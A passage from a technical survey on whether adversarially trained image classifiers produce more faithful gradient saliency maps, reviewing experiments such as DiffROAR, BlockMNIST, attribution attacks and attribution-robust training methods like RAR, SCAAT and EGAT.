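They may also diverge for large $\ell_\infty$ budgets. Lunk and colleagues found that sparsity kept rising with the budget, while Srinivas and colleagues found that naturalness peaked and then declined. Photographs don't naturally vary in only a few isolated pixels, so pushing gradients towards sparsity should eventually make them less natural. Neither group measured both properties on the same networks, and the decline that Srinivas and colleagues found on CIFAR10 was for other kinds of robust training. For now, the accounts are best treated as complementary, though the manifold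 account better explains why the maps look like objects.

### From aligned gradients to robustness

If robust networks have aligned gradients, training a network to have aligned gradients might make it robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this without showing the network any altered images. They added a term to the ordinary loss that compares the gradient of each class score with a target direction $g(x, c)$:

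$$L_{\text{total}} = L(x,y) + \lambda\sum_{c}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x S_c(x),\, g(x,c)\big)\Big)$$

The term constrains only the direction of the gradient. This matters because shrinking the gradient is already known to make networks more robust.

Nobody knows the correct target directions, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. Three of them point from the current image towards a representative of class $c$, which may be one arbitrary training image, the average image of the class, or the image of that class nearest to the current one. The fourth comes from a diffusion model. By Bayes' rule,

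$$\nabla_x\log p(c\mid x) = \nabla_x\log p(x\mid c) - \nabla_x\log p(x)$$

and a diffusion model can estimate both terms on the right. The subtraction removes whatever makes the image more realistic in general and leaves what makes it more typical of the class.

The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 on unaltered images and under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

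| Training | Unaltered | $\ell_2$ attack, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $\ell_\infty$ attack, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients towards one arbitrary image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

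Training the gradients gave the network substantial robustness, but lowered ordinary accuracy more than adversarial training did. Adversarial training also remained better against the kind of attack used in its training. On STL, however, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion-based method reached 65.96 per cent accuracy under $\ell_2$ attack, against 46.33 per cent for the better of the two adversarially trained networks. It also did better on CIFAR10 when Ganz and colleagues doubled the $\ell_2$ budget to 1, with 30.43 per cent against 25.26. Adding the gradient term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack from 43.54 to 45.78 per cent.

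Ganz and colleagues concluded that the connection between robustness and aligned gradients runs in both directions. Their results show that constraining the gradient's direction can make a network robust, but the role of human perception is less clear. The researchers had no accepted measure of alignment, so they judged it by looking at altered images, as Tsipras and colleagues had done. Training gradients to point towards one arbitrary training image per class gave 46.63 per cent accuracy under $\ell_2$ attack and achieved most of the gain seen with the diffusion model. Much of the robustness may therefore come from giving the network a consistent gradient direction for each class, whether or not that direction looks meaningful to a person.

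## Whether the cleaner maps say more about the decision

A robust network's saliency maps look cleaner, but they may still show little about why the network chose one class over another. The problem is clearest in maps made from a single logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that such a map can change completely while the network's decisions all stay the same.

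### A function that every class shares

Take any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to every logit. The probability of class $c$ becomes

$$\frac{\exp(S_c+g)}{\sum_k\exp(S_k+g)}=\frac{e^{g}\exp(S_c)}{e^{g}\sum_k\exp(S_k)}=p_c$$

Adding the same function $g$ of the input image to every logit leaves the network's probabilities unchanged for every image, but changes the gradient of the logit for class $c$ from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c+\nabla g$. Since $g$ can be any differentiable function, the gradient map for an image can be made to show any pattern.

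Suppose an image has only two pixels, $x_1$ on the dog's muzzle and $x_2$ on the grass. The logit for "boxer" is $2x_1+5x_2$ and the logit for "tiger cat" is $-x_1+5x_2$. The boxer map has the values 2 and 5, so it is brightest on the grass. Yet the grass adds the same amount to both logits, so it has no effect on the choice between them.

The difference between the two logits is $3x_1$, and its gradient correctly gives the grass a value of zero. This works in general, because any shared function cancels when one logit is subtracted from another. The difference also has a direct meaning, since $S_a-S_b=\ln(p_a/p_b)$. The gradient of the loss has the same advantage. Srinivas and Fleuret's formula for it can be rearranged, using the fact that the probabilities add up to one, into

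$$\nabla L=-\nabla S_c+\sum_k p_k\nabla S_k=-\sum_k p_k\,\nabla(S_c-S_k)$$

where $c$ is the correct class. The loss gradient is therefore a weighted sum of logit differences, in which likelier rivals count for more. Its drawback is that it nearly vanishes when the network is confident. If $p_c$ is 0.9999, the weights of all the rivals add up to 0.0001, and small irregularities left over from training can dominate the map.

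*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated the problem on a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet. After an alteration of this kind, heatmaps made from logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever the class, while heatmaps made from probabilities did not change. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that even without tampering, two training runs could produce networks with the same outputs near an image but very different logit gradients.

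Adversarial training does not directly remove a function added equally to every class's logit, because the loss depends only on the probabilities, for both original and altered images. A cleaner logit map is therefore weak evidence about the decision unless loss gradients, probability gradients or logit differences improve too. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), the results of gradient-based methods varied considerably depending on whether they explained logits or probabilities.

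Logit gradients usually have some recognisable structure, which is puzzling if they can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation is that a classifier also contains a rough model of what images look like. If we treat $\exp(S_c(x))$ as proportional to the joint probability of image $x$ and class $c$, softmax is Bayes' rule, and for equally common classes $\nabla S_c=\nabla\log p(x\mid c)$. The map then shows what would make the image more typical of its class, including whatever makes images of any class look realistic.

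To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained ResNet-18 networks in three ways on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. The first method brought the implied image model closer to the real data, the second pushed it further away, and the third penalised the size of the logit gradient. They then deleted the pixels that each map ranked as least important and measured the network's accuracy. The first and third methods gave the best maps on this test. Networks trained in these ways might tolerate deletions better, so Srinivas and Fleuret also used all the maps to delete pixels from the images given to one ordinary network. The maps from the first and third methods still did better than the ordinary network's own. These maps are evidently good at finding pixels that matter for the task. But a map computed from one network cannot show how another network reached its output, so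 success on this second test does not establish faithfulness.

### Retraining on the highlighted pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients carry more information about the class than those with the smallest. Their test, DiffROAR, builds on an earlier method called remove-and-retrain:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients.
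2. Make one copy of the data that keeps only the top $k$ per cent of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom $k$ per cent. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

If the new networks reach 80 per cent on the top pixels and 70 per cent on the bottom ones, the score is 10 points. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the largest gradients were less informative.

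Shah and colleagues ran the test on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet. Among ordinary networks, small fully connected ones scored above zero on SVHN but did no better than a random ranking on Fashion-MNIST, while ResNets had negative scores on CIFAR10 and ImageNet whenever $k$ was below 40. Adversarially trained networks scored above zero on all four data sets, and a larger perturbation budget raised the score. On SVHN with $k=10$, they beat ordinary networks by roughly 10 to 30 points. The main experiments used the logit of the predicted class, but the results also held for loss gradients, so a shared function cannot account for them.

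Retraining solves one problem with pixel flipping, because masked images are no longer unlike the data the network was trained on. But the test then measures how well a new network, rather than the original, can predict the label from the selected pixels, and the two networks may use those pixels differently. The shape of the mask can also reveal the class. A map that traces the outline of a dog leaves a dog-shaped set of pixels, and a new network could learn from that shape even if the original network relied on something else.

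Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, used the same test on a more general kind of adversarial training. Instead of a fixed budget, the attacker faces a cost $h(\delta)$ for each alteration. For small alterations,

$$\max_\delta\big[L(x+\delta)-h(\delta)\big]\approx L(x)+h^*(\nabla_xL),\qquad h^*(z)=\max_\delta\big[\delta^\top z-h(\delta)\big]$$

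For a single pixel, for example, if $\delta^2/4\varepsilon$ is subtracted from the attacker's gain for an alteration of size $\delta$, the best alteration is $\delta=2\varepsilon z$ and the net gain is $\varepsilon z^2$. Training against this attacker is therefore equivalent to penalising the squared gradient. The dual norm is the special case in which nothing is subtracted for alterations within the budget and alterations outside it are forbidden. An experimenter can thus choose a penalty for the map and derive the term to subtract from the attacker's gain. Gong and colleagues did this for an $\ell_1$ penalty, for the elastic net (an $\ell_1$ penalty plus a squared $\ell_2$ penalty), and for a group penalty that favours maps made of a few whole patches.

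They trained EfficientNet classifiers on ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, and made their maps from probabilities, which avoids the shared-function problem. The table shows some of the results. DiffROAR is an average over values of $k$ from 10 to 90, and the Gini index measures how concentrated the map is in a few pixels.

| Training | DiffROAR (points) | Gini index | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
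| Ordinary | 1.81 | 46.53% | 89.04% |
| $\ell_1$ penalty, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | 2.95 | 56.73% | 90.46% |
| $\ell_1$ penalty, $\varepsilon=0.05$ | 2.12 | 62.04% | 84.13% |
| $\ell_1$ penalty, $\varepsilon=0.10$ | 1.97 | 65.53% | 78.85% |
| Elastic net, best setting | 3.24 | 57.35% | 87.67% |
| Group penalty, strongest setting | 0.40 | 52.70% | 83.80% |

Mild training improved the score by at most about 1.4 points. Stronger $\ell_1$ training made the maps sparser but the score worse, so a sparser map is not necessarily more informative. Shah and colleagues, by contrast, had found that larger budgets helped, though the two experiments used different networks and data. Gong and colleagues also took the maps from an EfficientNet but retrained a ResNet-34, which makes their scores even less direct evidence about the network being explained.

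Gong and colleagues also claim that their maps gain sparsity without losing fidelity, which they define as agreement with the plain input gradient. Their maps are plain input gradients, so the fidelity claim is true by definition and does not show whether the gradient explains the decision.

### Data with a known answer

With real photographs, nobody knows for certain which pixels a network uses. Shah and colleagues therefore built a data set called BlockMNIST, in which each image has one block above another. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square with lines through it, which is the same for both classes. The digit is at the top in half the images.

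Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking out the square left almost every prediction unchanged. An accurate map should therefore highlight only the digit for both kinds of network. The gradients of adversarially trained networks did this, but those of ordinary networks also highlighted the square.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the ordinary network's gradients highlight places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. To check this, they made a version of the data with the digit always at the top. The ordinary network's gradients then highlighted only the digit.

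They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. Suppose an input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label (+1 or −1), and the other nine are zero. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient is zero at the last five positions and has the same size at each of the first five, wherever the label is. In experiments, ordinary networks gave equal weight to the first five positions, consistent with the theorem, but a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 0.35 picked out the position that held the label.

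How robust training removes the leakage was a question that Shah and colleagues largely left to later work, but a small calculation shows one way it can happen. An ordinary classifier can simply add up the first five numbers. If the label is +1, the sum is 1, but an attacker who lowers each number by 0.35 reduces it to $1-5\times0.35=-0.75$, and the prediction flips. A robust classifier can instead ignore any number between −0.5 and 0.5:

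$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-0.5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i-0.5)\big]$$

The attack lowers the informative number only to 0.65, which is still above the threshold, and the other four numbers never exceed it. The gradient of this function is 1 at the informative position and 0 everywhere else.

The ordinary classifier's gradient correctly shows that the sum responds to a change at any of the five positions, but not which part of this particular input produced the output. The robust classifier's gradient shows both, because that classifier no longer responds to small changes where there is no evidence. This is a good reason to think that adversarial training can make gradients more faithful as explanations of single decisions, and not just more pleasant to look at. However, the result comes from an artificial task in which the evidence is always in one place and the rest of the image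 is irrelevant.

Gong and colleagues used a richer artificial data set with ten classes, where each image has a background, a region that shows where the object is, and a smaller region with the features that distinguish its class. When they counted only the distinguishing features as correct, elastic-net training raised the maps' precision (the share of highlighted pixels that belonged to those features) from 16.22 to 31.29 per cent. It also raised their recall (the share of those features' pixels that were highlighted) from 44.47 to 65.65 per cent. When they also scored how well the maps separated the locating region from the background, precision and recall both fell, because the robust networks' maps suppressed the locating region too. These scores assume that the networks used the distinguishing features. Shah and colleagues checked the corresponding assumption for BlockMNIST by blanking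 out the square.

### Finding the object in twelve networks

The largest comparison, *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022), applied nine attribution methods to twelve ImageNet networks. These were ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five designs, plus two ResNet-50s trained with AdvProp, which mixes original and adversarial images. For each design, the study used 2,000 photographs that both versions classified correctly, each with one marked object covering at most half of the image.

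The methods fall into three families. Input gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which here also relies on gradients, score individual pixels. CAM and Grad-CAM use the last convolutional layer. RISE, LIME, Extremal Perturbation and Meaningful Perturbation hide or blur parts of the image and measure how the output changes. The table shows the scores for ResNet-50, with the ordinary network before the arrow and the adversarially trained one after it. CAM scored almost the same as Grad-CAM. Box overlap is the percentage of maps in which the highlighted area and the marked box shared more than half of their combined area.

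| Method | Pointing game (%) | Box overlap (%) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 64.50 → 86.15 | 36.45 → 54.05 | 0.585 → 0.500 | 0.125 → 0.078 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.30 → 86.65 | 40.55 → 51.35 | 0.630 → 0.530 | 0.086 → 0.045 |
| SHAP | 74.05 → 87.35 | 36.25 → 52.15 | 0.631 → 0.536 | 0.077 → 0.039 |
| Grad-CAM | 91.95 → 91.95 | 66.10 → 67.15 | 0.800 → 0.466 | 0.115 → 0.056 |
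| RISE | 93.20 → 92.05 | 52.60 → 65.75 | 0.819 → 0.469 | 0.108 → 0.050 |
| LIME | 81.05 → 78.80 | 45.50 → 46.95 | 0.803 → 0.471 | 0.108 → 0.042 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 91.25 → 90.15 | 58.00 → 57.90 | 0.809 → 0.481 | 0.122 → 0.057 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 72.70 → 63.95 | 33.45 → 30.85 | 0.738 → 0.517 | 0.125 → 0.087 |

Across the five designs, adversarial training significantly improved location scores only for the gradient-based family. Some individual methods differed from their family's average. RISE's box overlap rose by 4 to 18 points in all five designs, although its pointing-game scores fell slightly. For AlexNet, the oldest design, the box overlap of Integrated Gradients and SHAP fell by about 7 points.

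Even the improved gradient maps located the object less often than Grad-CAM did on the ordinary ResNet-50. The adversarially trained network was also much less accurate on ImageNet, at 56.25 per cent against the ordinary network's 76.15. Someone who only wants to know where the object is would do better to use Grad-CAM on the ordinary network.

Both location measures compare saliency maps with human annotation, so they are mainly evidence of plausibility. Gong and colleagues made a more demanding comparison, using photographs of 200 kinds of birds and recordings of experts' eye movements as they identified the species. They compared the brightest 5 per cent of each saliency map with the 5 per cent of the image that the experts had looked at most. The overlap was 33.42 per cent for ordinary training, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. After adversarial training with a plain $\ell_2$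 penalty, it was between 31.83 and 34.22 per cent, with no consistent trend as the penalty grew stronger.

This is compatible with the results on ImageNet. The ordinary maps already covered the whole bird, while the experts concentrated on one part, often the head. Adversarial training may clear the background without focusing the map on the part an expert would use. Gong and colleagues suggested that the networks rely on different features from the experts, which may still be useful. For plain adversarial training, they tested only the $\ell_2$ kind here, so a sparser kind might give a different result.

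Using the experts' gaze in training can raise the overlap. This version penalises the gradient most where the experts did not look, and alters the image in the opposite direction where they did. At the strongest setting the overlap rose to 50.62 per cent, while accuracy fell from 67.58 to 64.99 per cent. The training changes what the network responds to, not just how the maps look. But the overlap is measured against the experts' gaze, which was also the training target, so the increase is not independent evidence that the maps explain the network's decisions better.

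### Scores that depend on confidence

Deletion and insertion are supposed to measure faithfulness without human annotation. Deletion is the pixel-flipping test described earlier. Insertion starts from a blank image and restores pixels in order of importance, so a larger area under the curve is better. In the experiments of Nourelahi and colleagues, the adversarially trained networks did better on deletion and the ordinary ones did better on insertion for all nine methods.

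Differences in confidence explain much of this. The ordinary ResNet-50 assigned an average probability of 0.89 to its predicted class, while the adversarially trained one assigned 0.56. If both networks had equally good maps, and their probabilities fell in the same proportion as pixels disappeared, the robust network's curve would still be lower everywhere. The area under it would be 63 per cent of the ordinary network's, which counts as better on deletion and worse on insertion. The Grad-CAM scores show a similar pattern. Grad-CAM found the object equally often in both networks, but its insertion score for the robust network was 58 per cent of its score for the ordinary one, and its deletion score was 49 per cent.

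Nourelahi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.88 between a network's average confidence and its average deletion score, and of 0.78 for individual images. They advise against using deletion or insertion scores to compare networks whose confidence differs. Much of the apparent evidence on whether robust networks have more or less faithful maps is therefore unusable if it consists of these raw scores.

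The AdvProp networks allow a fairer comparison because they are about as confident as the ordinary ResNet-50. The version trained with the weaker attack had an average confidence of 0.91 and was slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the ordinary network, at 77.31 per cent. Its input gradients scored 75.60 per cent in the pointing game and 0.699 on insertion, against 64.50 per cent and 0.585 for the ordinary network. Grad-CAM's insertion score rose only from 0.800 to 0.820, so input gradients probably did not improve just because the network classifies incomplete images better. Deletion scores barely changed for input gradients and got worse for SHAP. These figures suggest a real but moderate improvement in gradient maps without a large loss of accuracy.

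### Skin lesions judged by eye

The difference between measuring a map and judging it by eye matters most where the map could influence a medical decision. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18 networks on 2,400 images to distinguish melanoma from two kinds of harmless skin lesion. They judged the maps by eye because they considered the existing tests unsuitable for robust networks.

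In the examples Margeloiu and colleagues showed, input gradients and Integrated Gradients were sharper after adversarial training and fell mostly inside the lesion. For melanoma, Integrated Gradients highlighted areas where the colour varied, a common sign of the disease. They took this as a hint that the network had learned medically relevant features. Other maps from robust networks highlighted hairs or dark regions of the image, or remained noisy. The maps of hairs look like failures, but they could be accurate if the networks rely on hairs.

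Some of their other results count against a simple reading of the clean gradients. In an occlusion test, they covered one square patch of the image at a time and recorded how much the predicted probability fell. This directly measures how the output depends on each region. If the robust networks relied only on the lesion, covering the surrounding skin should have had little effect, but for most of the budgets they tried, the maps were not confined to the lesion. Only a budget of 4.5 gave well-localised maps for all the images shown. Most of the Grad-CAM maps also assigned importance to the surrounding skin. The covering patch may have disturbed the networks, so the occlusion maps are not conclusive either.

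The maps also changed when Margeloiu and colleagues retrained the same network with a different random seed or changed the perturbation budget. For one image, the map showed the hairs at a budget of 1 and the lesion at larger budgets. The researchers proposed that each image has its own best budget, the one that gives the clearest explanation. Choosing the budget this way would select whichever network produces the map a doctor expects to see, and the doctor could not tell from that map whether the network in use relies on something else.

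## Training the explanation itself to resist attack

An attacker can also change the saliency map without changing the prediction. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, altered images too slightly for a person to notice. The predicted class stayed the same, but the saliency map changed drastically. A doctor could therefore see two scans that look identical and have the same diagnosis but different explanations.

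The function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+0.01\sin(100x_2)$ shows how this can happen. Its gradient is $(1,\cos(100x_2))$. At $x_2=0$ the gradient is $(1,1)$, so a gradient map gives both inputs the same importance. Raising $x_2$ by 0.0157 changes the output by only 0.01, but the importance the map gives $x_2$ drops from 1 to almost 0. Both maps correctly describe how the output responds to a tiny change at their own point. An unstable map can therefore be faithful, but only within a very small neighbourhood.

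Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, write the attack as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{with the predicted class unchanged}$$

where $I(x)$ is the saliency map and $D$ measures how much two maps differ. A common measure of stability is top-$K$ overlap, the share of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels that are still among the top $K$ after the attack. If $K$ is a quarter of all pixels, two unrelated maps overlap by 25 per cent on average.

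Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, adapted the attack to an $\ell_2$ budget:

1. Start from a random alteration within the budget that leaves the predicted class unchanged.
2. Add up the current map's scores at the $K$ pixels that ranked highest in the original map.
3. Change the image in the direction that lowers this sum fastest, and pull it back if it leaves the budget.
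4. If the class has changed, halve the step and try again. Otherwise return to step 2.

Step 3 needs the derivative of a gradient. In a ReLU network, that derivative is zero almost everywhere because the gradient is constant within each linear piece. Levine and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation.

Adversarial training for classification gives uneven protection against such attacks. On MNIST, Levine and colleagues measured an overlap of 57.3 per cent for an ordinary network and 58.5 per cent for an adversarially trained one. On photographs of flowers, Sarkar and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the overlap from 8.1 to 55.9 per cent. Levine and colleagues attacked input gradients with large $\ell_2$ alterations, while Sarkar and colleagues attacked Integrated Gradients with $\ell_\infty$ alterations, so the benefit may depend on the map and the attack.

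### Penalising the movement of the map

The remedy has the same two-part structure as adversarial training. An attacker searches for an alteration that moves the map as much as possible, and the weight update then reduces that movement along with the classification loss. In the simplest version, from Levine and colleagues, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|_2^2\Big]$$

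where $g$ is the input-gradient map, $\tilde x$ is the attacked image and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This raised the overlap on MNIST to more than 80 per cent with a slight loss of accuracy.

*Robust Attribution Regularization* (RAR; Jiefeng Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses Integrated Gradients instead. It computes attributions along the path from the original image to the altered one and penalises their total size. These attributions add up to the change in the function between the two images, so the sum of their absolute values is at least as large as that change. Penalising them therefore also limits how much altering the image can change the output.

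Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, argued that a penalty should cover the map of the rival class as well as that of the correct one. They used class activation maps, which resemble Grad-CAM but whose cells add up to the class logit. Let $y$ be the correct class and $r$ the class that a successful attack makes the network predict. The attack has to close the original gap between their logits, and a map's total cannot change unless its cells do. This gives

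$$\tfrac12\Big(\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1+\|I(x,r)-I(x',r)\|_1\Big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(S_y(x)-S_r(x)\big)$$

where $x'$ is the attacked image. If the logits are 5 for "boxer" and 3 for "tiger cat", the cells of the two maps must change by at least 2 in total, however clever the attack. If training keeps the change below that, the attack cannot succeed. The rival is unknown during training, so Boopathy and colleagues weight each wrong class by its probability on the altered image.

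This penalty produced robust classifiers without any adversarial classification loss. On MNIST, under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 0.3, the better of its two versions had 84.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 89.0 for ordinary adversarial training and 12.5 for a penalty on the correct class alone. Under perturbations of up to 0.4, larger than those used in training, its accuracy was 38.5 per cent, while that of adversarial training was zero. The loss of accuracy was larger on a reduced version of ImageNet, where the penalty gave 65.5 per cent on unaltered images, compared with 79.0 for adversarial training.

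Sarkar and colleagues noted that RAR treats a given change the same way whether the pixel was important or not. They proposed two penalties:

- **Attribution change.** If the attack pushes a pixel's score against its original sign, the penalty is the size of the change. If the score moves further in its original direction, the penalty also depends on how large it was, so changes to important pixels cost more.
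- **Contrast between classes.** This term rewards a concentrated map for the correct class and an even map for its closest rival.

The next table compares the four methods. Sarkar and colleagues tested both RAR and their own method. The class activation maps have a different score, the rank correlation between the map before the attack and the map after it.

| Method | What the penalty reduces | Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | With penalty |
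|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Distance between input gradients | MNIST, overlap | 57.3% | 58.5% | over 80% |
| RAR | Attributions along the path to the altered image | Fashion-MNIST, overlap | 39.0% | 46.1% | 72.1% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Weighted attribution change, lack of contrast | Fashion-MNIST, overlap | 39.0% | 46.1% | 81.5% |
| Boopathy and colleagues | Change in the maps of correct and rival classes | MNIST, correlation | −0.09 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

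For class activation maps, adversarial training already gave most of the stability. For the other maps, the explicit penalty contributed much more.

A stronger attack might still move any of these maps. Levine and colleagues therefore also developed a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that covers every alteration up to a given size. It applies to a way of computing maps, not to their training penalty. The procedure adds random noise to many copies of the image, marks the highest-scoring pixels in each copy, and records how often it marked each pixel. If pixel $i$ has frequency $\bar h_i$, no alteration of $\ell_2$ length up to $\rho$ can move it below pixel $j$ as long as

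$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i)-\frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\Big)\ge\bar h_j$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 2 appears because the alteration may lower one frequency while raising the other. With $\rho/\sigma=0.1$, a pixel marked in 90 per cent of copies is certain to stay at or above any pixel marked in up to 86 per cent. The exact frequencies would need infinitely many copies. With 8,192 copies of an ImageNet photograph and 95 per cent confidence, the threshold falls to about 79 per cent. The certificate shows that the averaged map is stable, but not that the marked pixels explain the decision.

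### Perturbing only the low-scoring pixels

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *SCAAT*, used an adversary for a different purpose. Their method, saliency constrained adaptive adversarial training, aims for maps that are sparse and faithful, and they did not test it against attacks on the map. It starts with the gradient map of each training image and selects the lowest-scoring share $q$ of the pixels. The adversary may alter only those pixels, and looks for the change that most affects the network's probabilities. Training then minimises

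$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,D_{\text{out}}\big(f(x+\delta^*),f(x)\big),\qquad \delta^*_k=0\ \text{for high-scoring pixels } k$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of class probabilities, $D_{\text{out}}$ measures how far the two lists differ, and $\delta^*$ is the adversary's alteration. The network learns to ignore the low-scoring pixels and is free to stay sensitive to the rest. After an initial period, the method raises $q$ for an image if the network still classifies the altered version correctly, and lowers it otherwise. An image that is mostly background therefore ends up with a larger share of pixels open to attack.

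A ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 68.7 to 68.2 per cent. Xu and colleagues measured faithfulness by replacing up to a fifth of each image with random pixels, once starting with the least important region and once starting with the most important. They then divided the average drop in score when the most important regions were replaced first by the drop when the least important were replaced first. This ratio rose from 3.84 to 321.

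Almost all of that rise comes from the denominator, the drop after replacing unimportant regions, which fell from 0.085 to 0.001. The drop for important regions, calculated by multiplying each ratio by its denominator, was 0.33 before and 0.31 after. On CIFAR10, the drop for important regions fell from 0.48 to 0.17, so the highlighted regions mattered less to the output than before, even though the ratio rose from 2.18 to 960. A large improvement in this ratio is expected because training directly reduces sensitivity to low-scoring pixels.

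The result is still partly real, because if the network really ignores the dark parts of the map, the map is right about them. But the method partly makes the map right by changing the network to fit it. Suppose the first map misses a useful patch of fur. The adversary attacks the patch, the network learns not to use it, and the map's low score for it becomes correct. Xu and colleagues acknowledged the risk of making a network insensitive to critical features. They suggested selecting pixels with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, but this would take much more computation. Even the standard version took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, and a version with a one-step attack took 1.4 times as long.

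### Combining an adversary with a reference mask

A stable map may still be stable in the wrong place, as Chen and colleagues pointed out in 2026. Their method, explanation-guided adversarial training (EGAT), therefore adds a reference mask that indicates where the map should be bright. It uses Grad-CAM maps, written $\Phi(x)$ here, and minimises four terms:

$$L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{egl}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{reg}}$$

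- $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on the unaltered image.
- $L_{\text{adv}}$ penalises differences between the original and the attacked image, both in the predicted probabilities and in the Grad-CAM map.
- $L_{\text{egl}}$ penalises differences between the map and the reference mask.
- $L_{\text{reg}}$ blends two images of the same class. It asks the network to classify the blend correctly and to give it a map that is the same blend of the two original maps. It also penalises the total brightness of each map.

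The adversary in $L_{\text{adv}}$ tries to change the prediction, not the map, so EGAT never trains on the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues. Chen and colleagues did not measure top-$K$ overlap, and their evidence that the maps stay stable consists of heatmaps for three photographs of dogs.

The reference mask is a greyscale copy of the input, so it needs no human annotation. Chen and colleagues argue that it captures contrast and the edges of objects. But a greyscale copy is bright wherever the photograph is bright, so for a black dog on snow, it directs the map to the snow. Sarkar and colleagues had already criticised an earlier method, which trained maps to resemble the image, for failing when the object is darker than its surroundings or when there are bright pixels elsewhere.

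Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on eight sets of photographs, four from the VLCS collection of everyday objects and four from wildlife cameras at different locations. They report a 37 per cent gain in adversarial accuracy with a 16 per cent increase in training time, though they do not name the comparison network in their text. Averaging their results over all eight sets gives an adversarial accuracy of 56.5 per cent for EGAT and 13.1 per cent for ordinary training.

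They also measured two properties of the maps. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted probability after removing the most highlighted pixels, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those pixels remain, so lower is better. EGAT had the highest comprehensiveness of eight methods on five of the eight datasets, but the best sufficiency on only one. Ordinary training had better sufficiency than EGAT on the other seven. On one set of wildlife photographs, EGAT's comprehensiveness was 86.5 and its sufficiency 51.3, so the network's prediction depended on the highlighted pixels, but those pixels alone were usually not enough to support it.

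Chen and colleagues removed the mask term and the adversarial term in turn to find out what each contributed. The table shows their results averaged over the four wildlife sets.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4 | 10.5 | 52.3 | 25.8 |
| EGAT without masks | 83.6 | 52.3 | 55.3 | 37.3 |
| EGAT without the adversary | 86.1 | 21.5 | 59.0 | 20.8 |
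| Full EGAT | 84.2 | 50.1 | 66.2 | 48.8 |

The adversary accounts for most of the gain in robustness. On six of the eight sets, the version without masks matched or beat full EGAT on adversarial accuracy. The rival methods in the main comparison did not include standard adversarial training, so the version without masks is the fairest baseline for judging what the masks add.

The masks improve the explanations less consistently than the averages suggest. Adding them to the adversarial version raised comprehensiveness on four of the eight data sets and improved sufficiency on only two. Most of the average gain in comprehensiveness came from two camera locations. Chen and colleagues conclude that the masks significantly improve interpretability, but their figures support this for only some data sets. Both scores also depend on how confident the network is and how it reacts to damaged images.

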